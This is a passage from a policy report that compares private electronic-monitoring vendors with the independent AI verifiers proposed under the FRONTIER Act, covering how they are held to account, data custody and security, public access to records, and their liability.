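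The agency charged the maximum penalties the contracts allowed and agreed an improvement plan with Serco, which also changed its senior leadership. The backlog fell below 400 in November 2024, and Serco met all 14 targets in March 2026. This is the clearest example in these audits of a government using a contract to improve a vendor's work.

However, one of those targets measures attempts to fit a tag. Serco meets it by trying twice within the required time in 95 percent of adult cases. In February 2026 it met the target but had fitted tags to only 62 percent of the people it visited. The other 38 percent weren't all Serco's fault, since some people weren't at home or refused, and some orders contained mistakes. The contract presumably counts attempts because Serco controls them, but the public needs people to be wearing tags.

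The agency didn't know how many people were going unmonitored. In March 2026 it was reviewing about 8,900 cases, or 24 percent of the people who were supposed to be wearing a tag. The figure included some finished cases that staff had left open by mistake, but it left out people whose tags had been disconnected for at least two weeks.

Serco had planned from the start to cut costs by sending one officer instead of two on more visits, which would have almost halved its field workforce, but the change was delayed. The ministry has since agreed to pay up to £48 million extra over the life of the contract, including up to £6 million for Serco to keep staff while demand rises. Hart's model predicts this kind of bargaining, in which the vendor can cut costs on its own but the government has to pay for anything beyond what the contract requires.

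### What an IVO would promise

Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, the government would license IVOs but developers would hire them, so there would be no government contract to enforce. But Hart and colleagues point out that a regulation can also be treated as an incomplete contract, and the bill requires something close to a contract. An IVO applying for a licence would have to submit a plan covering its tests, its procedure for prescribing fixes, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element adequate.

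This lets the specialists write the specification, which is sensible when they know more than officials about testing AI. But a plan would still leave room for weak testing. Suppose an IVO promises that biologists will try to get dangerous help from each new model. Sending two junior biologists for a week might fit the plan as well as sending six experienced ones for a month. The IVO would keep the money it saved by sending the smaller team, while the public would bear the risk of any danger that team missed.

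The strongest argument in the model for private assessors is that they would invent better tests, which matters in AI because methods go out of date quickly. But the private owner in the model innovates because the government will pay for the results. An IVO's customer would be the developer, which may not want to pay for a test that its AI system is more likely to fail. Much of the private advantage could disappear unless officials paid for better tests, perhaps from a common levy.

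The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that the IVO had submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The last ground is any failure to comply with the IVO's obligations under section 5. Read literally, this would include sending one supplemental report a day late.

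The bill tells the Under Secretary to set out when an IVO must take corrective action, so regulations could add steps milder than loss of its licence. But section 5 sets fines only for developers. If losing the licence is the main penalty, an official may hesitate to make the finding that triggers it. Officials could then tolerate violations for years, as they did in Maryland.

### Whether officials could check an assessor

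A small team in the Under Secretary's office could read everything the office received, if somebody had the job of doing so. If there were ten large developers, five of them very large, they and their IVOs would send at least 70 documents a year on the bill's default schedule: ten assessment reports, ten responses to those reports, ten compliance audits and forty summaries of the risks from internal use.

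Officials would find it much harder to tell whether an IVO had reached the right conclusion. They might need to repeat a test on the developer's systems, and developers and IVOs also want to hire the people who can do this. The bill provides for expert panels, but they would advise on issuing and revoking licences. Large developers' registration fees would cover only the cost of registration, so the office would need other funding to supervise IVOs.

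The bill's most useful tool here is the ad hoc assessment. At any time, the Under Secretary could order one to reproduce an IVO's findings, check that a developer had made the recommended fixes, or reassess after an incident or a major change to a model. The office would need only enough expertise to choose the question and understand the answer. But the bill sets no minimum number of these assessments, and a busy office might order none until something went wrong. Congress could require a repeat of one assessment in five, chosen at random, much as the researchers in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the pollution readings. In this example, that would mean at least two a year.

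The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would also count the licensed IVOs and examine their capacity and any barriers to new entrants in its yearly report on IVOs' independence. GAO would not have to test whether assessments were correct, or whether the Under Secretary's staff had checked any of them. The review could therefore miss the most serious failures, as Orange County's 2012 audit seems to have done. Congress could fix this by asking GAO to also examine a sample of assessments.

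### Revoking a licence when few replacements exist

Suppose the five very large developers share three IVOs, each with room for two clients. If one IVO loses its licence, the other two can serve only four developers. The fifth would still be legally required to retain an IVO, would face a fine of up to $1 million a day without one, and would have no grace period under section 5 to find a replacement. The Under Secretary would be under pressure to delay the revocation or rush through a licence for a new firm. GAO's yearly count might give some warning of the shortage but wouldn't end it.

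Milder penalties would be easier to use. Congress could let the Under Secretary fine an IVO, make it repeat a poor assessment at its own expense, or stop it from taking new clients, as Maryland did with two of its monitoring companies. The British agency kept Serco on and got better work from it. But officials might never impose a harsher penalty, however bad the work became.

Orange County did go further, but it already ran a monitoring centre with its own employees, and before it dismissed Sentinel it had been considering whether they could take over the contracted programme. The Under Secretary might lack that advantage. A small public team able to carry out a full assessment would provide a similar fallback, at least for one developer at a time. Until it was needed for that, the team could repeat some of the IVOs' tests.

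## Keeping the data available, secure and limited to its purpose

Custody can fail in four ways. An assessor that holds the data can lose its licence or go out of business, and somebody then has to take charge of its records. The data can be unavailable while the holder is still in business. Outsiders can steal it, and people with permission to see it can use it for a new purpose, which is called secondary use. Protecting against one failure can make another more likely. For example, a spare copy helps in an outage but gives a thief a second place to break into.

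### The database that filled up

In October 2010 a database at BI Incorporated, the company that runs ICE's monitoring programme, reached its limit of about 2.1 billion records, such as GPS positions and alcohol readings. Fox News reported that the system shut down on a Tuesday morning and that corrections agencies in 49 states received no notifications about some 16,000 people for about 12 hours. The failure also affected BI's home curfew units and breath tests.

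BI's database expert blamed a programming error, according to The Badger Herald, a student newspaper in Wisconsin. The database apparently still had storage space. The largest number that a standard 32-bit integer can hold is 2,147,483,647, so the software probably numbered its records with that type and ran out. BI raised the limit to more than a trillion records that day. Some of its developers had known that a limit existed, but nobody was tracking how quickly the database was approaching it.

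BI doesn't seem to have lost any location data. The devices kept recording, and agencies could review Tuesday's movements once the system came back that night, but they couldn't respond to them during the day. If a man had entered a forbidden zone at noon, his officer wouldn't have found out until that night.

The outage, caused by a vendor's mistake, affected about 300 people in Wisconsin. Officials there had police and probation agents hold 139 people in local jails until staff could check where each had been. None of the 139 had known that the tracking was down.

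BI said it began calling state corrections departments within five minutes of identifying the problem, which is much better than the silence in the Louisiana cases. Wisconsin's corrections department described the failure as beyond its control. That was true on the day, but a contract could have required BI to report how full its database was.

A twelve-hour outage would usually matter much less for an archive of AI evaluations, because nobody needs to read it minute by minute. It could matter if officials were preparing an emergency order against a model. Permanent loss is the greater danger for AI. BI's customers avoided it because the ankle devices had kept their own readings. The equivalent backup for an AI archive would be the developer's original files, but officials may not trust those files, which is partly why the outside copy exists.

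### When the monitoring company stops

A supplier reportedly caused a longer failure in South Carolina. According to Ted Law, a law firm in the state, Nationwide GPS Monitoring ended its contract with a local company, Divine Providence GPS, on 8 January 2026 and stopped providing equipment and software. Divine Providence could no longer track about 144 defendants facing serious violent charges in three counties. A court found the company's owner in contempt and jailed him. The company also lacked the approval that state law requires. The firm gave this account on a page advertising its services, so the details deserve some caution.

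If the account is right, the courts relied on a company with which they probably had no contract. They could punish the owner of Divine Providence, but that wouldn't switch the software back on. Nationwide may have been entitled to drop a customer, and the defendants' location history was presumably also on its system.

South Carolina has a public alternative for some people. Its Department of Probation, Parole and Pardon Services has run a 24-hour centre since 2007 to handle alerts from its own GPS equipment. A centre like that could take over monitoring defendants from a failed private company, but only if it had spare devices and the authority to use them.

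In New Orleans, the monitoring company, the Assured Supervision Accountability Program (ASAP), chose to leave. Its owner, Matt Dennis, is the bail bondsman who had warned about poor supervision before the Rayburn killing. On 17 July 2026, the local radio station WRNO reported in *Ankle Monitoring Company Threatens To Stop Working With New Orleans* (2026) that ASAP could no longer cover its costs and planned to leave by 1 August, returning everyone in its programme to court. It wasn't clear whether judges would jail them or find another company.

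By 6 August, Dennis had stopped accepting people from the city and had removed a dozen from the programme since the previous Saturday, according to WRNO's *New Orleans Company Plans To End Ankle Monitoring Service* (2026). Between 175 and 200 people were still wearing his monitors, so at that pace the withdrawal would have taken more than two months. The slow exit gave judges time to decide what to do with each person, which the South Carolina courts didn't have.

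Dennis complained that judges weren't responding properly to violations and that some defence lawyers were telling clients not to pay. The first complaint had some support. An account published by the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, describes Dennis producing a thick pile of violation reports on a man ASAP had monitored, after a shooting that killed a woman and wounded three men. The district attorney blamed the judicial response rather than the monitor. The second complaint shows that a monitoring company funded by the people it monitors can fail when enough of them stop paying, even if the public still needs the service.

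ASAP may have been difficult to replace locally. The Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *2026 Electronic Monitoring Registered Agencies* (2026) lists ASAP at a New Orleans address, but City of Faith Prison Ministries in Monroe and Louisiana Monitoring and Tracking Services in Lafayette, both more than a hundred miles away.

An IVO licensed under the FRONTIER Act could disappear for similar reasons. If it had two clients and one left, it might not survive on the other's fees. Officials would then struggle to enforce the five-year retention rule against a company that no longer existed. The IVO might also rent its storage from a cloud company that could cut it off, as Nationwide reportedly did to Divine Providence. Some cloud companies develop frontier models themselves. Public funding wouldn't completely solve the problem, since a government contract can lapse, as the one for CVE, the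 public list of software flaws, nearly did in 2025.

### Police use of stored locations

Data kept for years also becomes useful to people who did not collect it. San Francisco's sheriff runs a monitoring programme for people awaiting trial, and Sentinel fits the devices. The sheriff shares location data with other law enforcement agencies without a warrant. According to the ACLU of Northern California, which sued the city on behalf of people in the programme, police can follow one person or search for everyone on a monitor who was near a crime. Law360 reported that the plaintiffs counted four requests for data in 2019, 41 in 2020 and 179 in 2021.

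Before May 2023, defendants first heard about the data sharing at Sentinel's office, after a judge had ordered the monitoring. According to their complaint, they had no lawyer with them and would go back to jail if they didn't sign. The court changed its procedure after they sued. A judge now reads the condition aloud with the defendant's lawyer present, and the condition allows sharing only until the case ends.

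A federal district court blocked the sharing for people under both procedures. In April 2025 the Ninth Circuit, in *Simon v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2025), kept the block only for people who had enrolled under the old procedure, of whom at most four remained. It held that the new procedure was probably constitutional because a judge assesses each defendant's risk and the defendant agrees to the terms with a lawyer present. The plaintiffs pointed out that San Francisco police can usually get a warrant within five to ten minutes. The majority answered that sharing without a warrant still helps police solve crimes quickly. That argument is reasonable when officers are chasing someone, but much weaker when they want to know where a person was last month.

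The plaintiffs challenged the rules as a whole, so they had to show that no use of them could be lawful. Despite the ruling, someone whose judge made no individual assessment could still bring a separate case. Judge Mendoza, who dissented in part, thought the sheriff had taken over the court's power to set the terms of release. The district court had declined to make the sheriff delete old data, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says he keeps indefinitely.

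Massachusetts courts have considered in more detail what police may do with stored data. In the state Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Jamie B. Johnson* (2019), a man on probation had worn a device that recorded his location every minute. About a year after several break-ins, when the monitoring had ended, police and probation officers compared his old records with the times and places of the crimes and found that he had been at or near each one. The court held that attaching the device had been a search, but a reasonable one given his criminal history. It held that looking up the old records was not a search, because he had no reasonable expectation of privacy about where he was when those crimes took place.

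In *Commonwealth vs. Anthony Govan* (2025), the court applied similar reasoning to people who haven't been convicted. A Boston detective investigating a shooting asked the probation service for anyone on a GPS monitor who had been nearby between 1:20 and 1:40 in the morning. The records matched five people. The detective then obtained an hour of Govan's movements, which seemed to fit those of a suspect. Govan was wearing the monitor because of an earlier domestic violence case. The court held that reviewing between twenty minutes and an hour of data in this way was not a search. In an article on the case, the EFF objects that a person whose alternative is jail can't meaningfully consent to the tracking.

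Defendants have had more success challenging the order to wear the monitor. In *Commonwealth v. Norman* (2020), summarised by Justia, the same court excluded location evidence in a robbery case because the order had violated the state constitution. According to Criminal Legal News, the trial judge had instead excluded it because the defendant had agreed to monitoring only to enforce the terms of his release, not for general police work.

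Massachusetts law limits the purposes for which a court may impose a monitor before trial, but it does much less to limit how police later use a short stretch of the data. The court has left the full record of a person's movements better protected. In *Johnson*, it warned that officials could use months of readings to map someone's whole life.

Public officials were responsible for the new uses of the data in both states. Police got the data in Massachusetts even though the probation service, not a private company, runs the system. A custodian outside the government could refuse informal requests if its contract required it to do so unless a court ordered otherwise.

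In AI, secondary use could mean an intelligence agency using an IVO's transcripts of hacking tests in its own operations, or the IVO using them to build a product for another client. If developers expected officials to use the archive against them in unrelated disputes, they would probably record less. An ankle monitor keeps recording even if its wearer fears how the data will be used, but a developer's staff can discuss a worrying test by phone and write nothing down. The FRONTIER Act's need-to-know rule restricts who may read incident reports, but a purpose limit would also have to restrict what those officials do with the information.

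### Why evaluation files attract thieves

A transcript of a successful hacking test may contain working attack steps, along with the prompt that got the model past its safeguards. Someone who stole it could skip much of the work of developing an attack. A competitor might care more about the scores, which could show how good an unreleased model is at programming and how soon its developer might sell it.

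Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. The report rates the security risks of giving outside evaluators various kinds of access. It rates the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation data as high, and the risk that the data would help someone bypass a model's safeguards as medium. Overall, though, it places access to evaluation data among the least risky kinds, and permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest. A custodian could therefore avoid the worst dangers by never storing model weights.

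These ratings rely heavily on expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Google, which would be subject to outside evaluation, supported the project. The ratings also concern an evaluator's access to a model, whereas a custodian might hold years of files from several companies.

Suppose that five developers each keep their own files, and that any well-run store has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, independent of the other stores. The developers could give copies to five separate custodians or to one shared custodian.

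| Arrangement | Chance that a given developer's files leak | Average number of developers exposed per year | Chance that one breach exposes all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own stores only | 2% | 0.10 | None |
| Plus five separate outside stores | About 4% | About 0.20 | None |
| Plus one shared outside store | About 4% | About 0.20 | 2% |

Making a second copy doubles the risk, whoever holds it. Storing the copies together doesn't raise the average risk any further, but it means one breach could expose all five developers' data. That breach could be more than five times as bad as a breach at one developer, because a thief could compare the files and find flaws that several models share. A shared store would also attract more capable attackers. But five developers together could pay for much better security than a small IVO could afford alone. If the shared store cut its risk to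 0.5 percent, each developer's total risk would be about 2.5 percent, well below the 4 percent in the table.

### Reading files without taking them away

An evaluator can avoid creating a second copy by working inside a secure environment that the developer provides. The controls in the RUSI report suggest how this might work. The developer creates an account for a single evaluation, and the evaluator logs in with a password and a hardware security key. The files stay in an enclave, a protected area of a computer that other programs can't read. The evaluator can examine the files but can't export them, and the system logs the session for later review. When the evaluation ends, the account expires automatically and both sides check that no access remains.

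Expiry matters because an intruder can get in months later through an account that nobody closed. Hurel and colleagues also suggest contract terms that require evaluators to report breaches and destroy data. They don't rule out copies altogether, since they say evaluators should have policies for storing and keeping transcripts.

This protects secrets well but is a poor way to preserve evidence, because the report makes developers responsible for all the technical controls. The developer would run the enclave and could later close it. The framework also deliberately excludes access by government regulators. A duty to destroy data could conflict with an IVO's duty to keep it, unless the contract made an exception for the IVO's supporting evidence.

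A custodian could use the same controls on its own system. Officials would read the most dangerous files in the custodian's enclave, and the developer could not delete them. This would still create a second copy of the files, but fewer people could make further copies.

### Backups, logs and deletion dates

A duplicate held by the government would protect the records if an IVO closed or had a dispute with its storage supplier. It would also give thieves another target, make other agencies more likely to request the files and raise questions under public-records law. Encryption would reduce these problems. The government could store the encrypted copy while a court or another independent body kept the key and released it only if the IVO failed or a judge approved a request. But the key would need a backup, because losing it would make the copy unreadable.

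A tamper-evident log is cheaper and carries less risk. When a file enters the archive, software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file does. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the hash in the next one no longer matches. A dishonest holder could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, but if it had already sent each day's final hash to the Under Secretary, the new hashes would not match those. The log could also record who opened each file and why, which would help expose secondary use.

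The hashes could help even an annual auditor whom the developer forbids to copy transcripts. The auditor could leave with a list of hashes, which reveal practically nothing about the transcripts' contents. If an investigator later demanded the transcripts, the hashes would show whether the developer had produced the same ones the auditor saw. But they couldn't restore a deleted file or reveal a test that the developer had never shown the auditor.

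Regulators would also need to know that someone other than the IVO could use the archive. Once a year, a government team could pick 50 files at random from the backup and try to open and understand them without the IVO's help. This would catch missing keys, obsolete file formats and an index that only one employee understood. The IVO's contract with its storage supplier could let the Under Secretary take over the payments and keep the service running for 90 days. A similar contract term in South Carolina might have kept the monitors working while the courts found another company. Suppliers would probably charge more for this term, and the government would have to pay for the test team.

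Purpose limits mean that investigators miss some leads. A rule requiring police to get a warrant for stored location data would have slowed the detective in Boston, although he didn't ask for the records until six days after the shooting. For AI, officials could use the archive to enforce the frontier AI law or deal with an imminent danger, but would need a court order for anything else. Developers would then have less reason to avoid writing down awkward findings.

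Deletion dates are harder to choose. The San Francisco plaintiffs wanted the sheriff to erase each person's location data when the criminal case ended. That would protect people who are never convicted. But if Massachusetts had erased Johnson's data when his probation ended, the police couldn't have matched him to the break-ins. The same conflict would arise with an AI archive, because officials may discover a flaw in a model years after the tests that should have revealed it.

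A single deletion date for all the data would therefore be a mistake. Test scores for a model that nobody runs any more soon lose their commercial value, so keeping them does little harm, but the danger from instructions for making a pathogen lasts indefinitely. The archive could keep the scores and the assessor's reasoning for longer, and delete the instructions as soon as the minimum retention period ends, unless an investigation is under way.

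## Public access to the records and liability of the holder

If a county runs its own monitoring server, a reporter can request the outage logs under the state's public-records law, and the county must release them or give a legal reason for refusing. But if a vendor runs the server, the county may truthfully answer that it doesn't have the logs, and the vendor may answer that the law applies only to public bodies, so the reporter may have no way to get them.

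Prosecutors in Baton Rouge could subpoena monitoring companies, which a reporter can't do. Someone harmed by a company's mistake can demand its files in a lawsuit, but only if the law allows the suit to go ahead. Liability rules therefore affect what the public can learn as well as who pays for the harm.

### The federal test for an agency record

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public access to "agency records", a term it doesn't define. The leading case on records in private hands is the Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). A private group of doctors and scientists had received about $15 million in federal grants to study diabetes treatments and produced more than 55 million records on over 1,000 patients. Their reports linked two drugs to heart disease, and federal officials relied on those reports when they proposed warning labels and suspended one of the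 drugs. Doctors who doubted the findings asked the researchers for the raw data, but they refused. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare also refused, because it had never obtained the data.

The Court sided with the department by seven votes to two, holding that an agency must create or obtain a document before it becomes an agency record. The department's unused right to take permanent custody of the data did not make them agency records, and neither did its reliance on the published reports. Justice Brennan, dissenting, would have looked at how important the records were to a public decision and how closely the agency was tied to them. He argued that secrecy inside "private organizations serving agencies" harms democracy as much as secrecy inside the agencies themselves.

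The government had also hired an outside body, the Biometric Society, to check the study. The Society read some of the raw data but sent officials only its report. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act could be in much the same position. It would keep transcripts that officials had a right to see, but under *Forsham* those transcripts wouldn't be agency records until officials obtained them.

*Forsham* concerned a grant, and the Court distinguished grants from contracts in which the government buys something for its own use. Monitoring contracts are the second kind. Sekera (2017) notes that a Justice Department manual treats agency control as the main consideration for contractors' records. An appeals court has judged control by four factors: whether the record's creator meant to keep control of it, whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely, how far officials have read or relied on it,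 and how far it has become part of the agency's files. In 1996 that court found that data tapes held off agency property were agency records because the agency had closely supervised and controlled them.

By that test, the location maps that BI supplies to ICE are probably agency records if officers use them to make decisions. BI's internal emails about how many operators to put on a night shift probably aren't, although they might explain a missed alert.

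In 2007 Congress added that records remain subject to FOIA when a government contractor maintains them for an agency "for the purposes of records management". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Treatment of Agency Records Maintained For an Agency By a Government Contractor* reads this narrowly. An agency can't avoid FOIA by sending its files to a storage company, but the amendment doesn't turn a contractor's own files into agency records. The amendment would clearly cover AI incident reports that the government paid a company to store. It probably wouldn't cover records held by an IVO, because the IVO would have a government licence but a contract only with the developer.

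### State laws and monitoring vendors

FOIA applies only to federal agencies, so most monitoring programmes come under state law, which varies. Florida's public-records statute treats a private company acting on behalf of a public agency as an agency. Wisconsin's statute requires a public body to release records that a contractor produced or collected under its contract with that body, as if the public body held them itself.

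In Kentucky, a prisoner asked for records of his phone calls in 2021. The prison answered that it didn't keep them and gave him the address of its phone vendor, Securus Technologies, a sister company of the monitoring firm Securus Monitoring. The Kentucky Attorney General's *26-ORD-179* (2026) upheld the refusal, finding that these weren't public records. In an Arizona lawsuit, the Human Rights Defense Center, which campaigns for prisoners' rights, takes the opposite view of a contractor's duties. HRDC (2025), the group's complaint rather than a court ruling, argues that GEO Group must release the state prison records it holds and that, if GEO refuses, the corrections department must make it cooperate.

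Records requests about monitoring itself have had mixed results. The Los Angeles Times used one to get Los Angeles County's own 2013 audit of its faulty GPS devices. Ader's *FOIA*, a 2019 request to the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, asked for Track Group's contract, device manuals, privacy policies and data-sharing policies. The sheriff's office released the contract, said it hadn't begun using Track Group's GPS service and suggested asking two other county offices. The request site still lists the request as partially completed.

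Direct access to location data can be dangerous, because a stalker could use it to find someone who wears a monitor. Dane County, Wisconsin, asks people who request GPS data to state their reason, the time and the exact address, and it weighs the competing interests before releasing anything. Outage logs and test results raise fewer privacy concerns.

In California, the state itself tried to keep a vendor's failures secret. Officials had found that the ankle monitors on more than 4,000 high-risk sex offenders and gang members were so unreliable that the public was "in imminent danger", according to IRE's *Parolee GPS ankle monitors* (2013). The Los Angeles Times' *Judge rules state GPS contract expansion violated bidding laws* (2013) reports that, in a later court dispute over the monitoring contract, the judge let the state reject a low bid from the manufacturer, 3M. But he also found that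 the problems fell well short of an emergency, so the state had acted illegally when it gave 3M's existing work to another company without competitive bidding.

The state first released its test report with light redactions, then got a judge to seal much more of it, citing public safety and public trust. The Los Angeles Times' *Redacted* compares the two versions. The heavier redactions hid the nine kinds of test that the devices had failed, including battery and durability tests. They also hid the fact that buildings blocked the devices' signals, which an offender might have exploited. But the public needed to know that the monitors didn't work, and hiding this to preserve "public trust" mainly protects the officials who bought them.

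### When someone can sue a contractor

A federal civil rights law allows suits against people, and sometimes private companies, who violate constitutional rights while using state authority. Gina Harper used this law to sue the company that extended her probation. The law doesn't normally cover federal contractors such as BI. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court also refused to allow damages claims directly under the Constitution against a company that ran a federal halfway house.

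Victims of people on monitors, or their families, would usually have to sue for negligence under state law, because *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) held that the Constitution doesn't generally require a state to protect people from private violence. They would have to show that the vendor owed the victim a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused the harm by doing so. The vendor could answer that its duty was to the court, or that the attacker caused the harm. The Rayburn prosecution was a criminal case, so it didn't settle whether the companies owed his victims damages.

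A county can sue a vendor for breaking their contract, but a victim usually can't enforce that contract unless the county and vendor meant it to benefit her. If the defendant hired the vendor, the county may have no contract to enforce.

Federal contractors have a further defence from a 1940 case, *Yearsley*. A construction company had flooded a farm while redirecting the Missouri River on the government's instructions. The Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within that authority.

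*GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026) concerned when a contractor can appeal a judge's rejection of that defence. Alejandro Menocal, whom ICE had held at GEO's detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, sued on behalf of detainees there. They alleged that GEO made them clean common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them only $1 a day for other work. The trial judge rejected the defence, finding that GEO's contract hadn't instructed it to adopt these policies, and GEO tried to appeal before trial. The U.S. Supreme Court held that *Yearsley* provides a defence to liability, not immunity from suit, so GEO can't appeal until the trial court has finished the case. All nine justices agreed on that result, but they didn't decide whether GEO had broken the law.

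The same rule would apply to GEO's subsidiary BI if somebody sued it over its work for ICE. BI could argue that it had followed ICE's instructions, but if the judge disagreed, it would have to go through a trial before it could appeal on that point. An IVO probably couldn't use this defence, because the developer would hire it and the government wouldn't direct its daily work. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO much stronger protection.

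### What the FRONTIER Act would keep secret

Section 5(r) of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from FOIA once they reach the Under Secretary. Under *Forsham*, FOIA would probably not cover materials that stayed with the IVO anyway, so the exemption matters when officials ask for them. Without it, an official might decide not to look at a transcript because obtaining it could make it available to anyone who filed a request.

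The exemption doesn't cover the incident reports and full audit reports that developers submit under section 4, so officials would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions to withhold them. It also doesn't mention copies that the Attorney General obtains. FOIA doesn't govern the states, so a copy sent to a state attorney general could come under that state's records law. Since 2009, Congress has required any new statute that exempts records from FOIA to cite the specific paragraph of FOIA that allows such exemptions, but section 5(r) cites only FOIA as a whole. A court would probably still apply the exemption because its wording is clear, but Congress could easily add the missing citation.

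The public would get the developer's redacted version of each assessment. Section 5(m) allows redactions only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. The developer must describe and justify the redactions. If officials dispute one, the Under Secretary can read the full report privately before ruling. A developer that refused to correct an excessive redaction could face a fine for not publishing the report as the section requires.

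The bill lets only officials start this review, however, so a reporter couldn't. FOIA normally lets a requester sue and make the agency defend its refusal in court, but Section 5(r) removes that check for assessment reports. The annual compliance audit doesn't even have the official review procedure.

Supporters of secrecy can argue that a developer's staff will speak more freely to an assessor if their words won't be made public. This argument is strong when reporting is voluntary, but weaker here because the bill would fine a very large developer that denied its IVO the records it reasonably needed. A developer could still avoid creating awkward records, however.

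Trade secrets need protection too, but FOIA already exempts them, along with confidential commercial information. The new exemption would therefore matter most for material that might not qualify for the existing one, such as a finding that a developer had skipped a promised test. The public has a strong interest in such findings, and disclosing them would rarely help a competitor.

Public safety is the best justification for the exemption. A transcript with working instructions for a weapon might be neither classified nor a trade secret, yet no agency should have to release it. But the bill exempts the whole file, including an assessor's reasoning that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The California case shows how officials can also use a real safety concern to hide failures.

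### The assessor's immunity

Section 5(q) protects an IVO from lawsuits over losses that result from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed, provided it had a licence at the time of the assessment, even if it later lost the licence. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. If a model's cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of property but hurt nobody, the owners couldn't recover anything from the IVO, even if it had lied. They could still sue the developer, which has no such immunity under the bill.

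The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the wrongdoer must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. Even extreme carelessness isn't enough. The family would have to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. An IVO that had complied with section 5 and the Under Secretary's rules would win automatically.

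The family also couldn't demand the IVO's files until the IVO had been given a chance to seek dismissal of the case and the court had ruled on any such request. The family would therefore have to describe the misconduct before seeing the documents most likely to reveal it, and it couldn't get them through FOIA either. An IVO employee might come forward, but the bill doesn't protect whistleblowers. An earlier draft did, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

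The immunity wouldn't cover every dispute. If thieves stole a developer's trade secrets from a badly protected archive and no catastrophe followed, the developer could still sue the IVO. The annual compliance auditor would get no immunity.

### Penalties for a dishonest assessor

Section 5(o) bans misrepresentation by an IVO but sets no fine for it. Fathom, which supports the bill, praises a market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill does require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence in some cases where the models it verified prove unsafe, but that would do little to deter a firm about to leave the business.

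Dishonest assessors would also face general criminal law. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison, and destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation by up to 20. These laws would also apply to developers, so destroying evidence could lead to prison even though section 5 sets no fine for failing to keep records. The IVO's immunity covers claims for loss, so it presumably wouldn't block a prosecution.

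Section 8 adds penalties for violating an emergency order against a model. The order binds anyone who knows about it and helps the developer carry out the forbidden activity, so it could bind an IVO.

| What the IVO does | Possible consequence besides losing its licence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessly approves an unsafe model | None from victims of a catastrophe | Immunity |
| Knowingly lies in a report | Up to five years in prison for those responsible | Proving that they knew it was false |
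| Destroys records to obstruct an investigation | Up to 20 years in prison for those responsible | Proving why they destroyed them |
| Causes death or serious injury through wilful misconduct | Damages | Clear and convincing evidence, with no early access to files |
| Helps a developer break an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | An order must already exist |

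The bill is therefore tougher on lying than section 5 alone suggests. It is weakest against an honest but careless assessor, which may be a more common problem.

### Narrower protections

Texas has a more selective way to protect companies' secrets. In 2020 two people requested records about the bidding for an electronic monitoring contract in Tarrant County. The county's probation department notified three vendors, which had ten business days to object. Two of them, including Sentinel, sent no comments. The third, Recovery Healthcare, objected to the release of several kinds of information. The Texas Attorney General's *OR2020-17429* (2020) required "specific factual evidence" of a trade secret and found it only for the company's customer information. The department had to withhold that information and insurance policy numbers, and release the rest.

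Congress could adopt a similar procedure for AI. A reporter could challenge a redaction, the developer would have to justify each hidden passage, and an official would decide after reading the full report. A court could hear appeals in private. Reviewing many requests would cost money, and the official would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a dangerous passage.

Delayed release would suit material that becomes less sensitive with time. Suppose the public could see an assessor's evidence two years after the developer retired the model, except for instructions that were still dangerous. If the developer retired the model four years after the assessment, the release would be due in year six, but the bill requires the IVO to keep the evidence for only five years. Unless Congress extended the retention period to the release date, the IVO could legally destroy the evidence before then.

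Without the immunity, few firms might apply for a licence, because one mistake could leave a small assessor liable for catastrophic losses far beyond what it could pay or insure against. But insurance can improve oversight. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to letting developers choose their own auditors, because insurers would risk their own capital on the assessment.

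A cap on damages would be a compromise, but a low cap might not make assessors more careful. Suppose an IVO has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of carelessly missing a flaw that causes $1 billion in losses, and an extra test costing $200,000 a year would halve that chance.

| Liability for careless assessment | Expected yearly saving from the extra test | Worth the $200,000 cost to the IVO? |
|---|---|---|
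| None | $0 | No |
| Capped at $50 million | $25,000 | No |
| Capped at $400 million | $200,000 | Breaks even |
| Unlimited, if the IVO can pay | $500,000 | Yes |

If an insurer covered the loss, the IVO would benefit from the test only through a lower premium, so the insurer would need a way to check that the test took place. A small IVO might also be unable to afford a $400 million policy. Congress could set a lower cap and also fine IVOs for careless work that officials discover before any disaster. Even with a $50 million cap, victims could sue over carelessness and obtain the IVO's files if Congress also removed the requirement to prove wilful misconduct.

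## Contractor-run safety databases in aviation and software security

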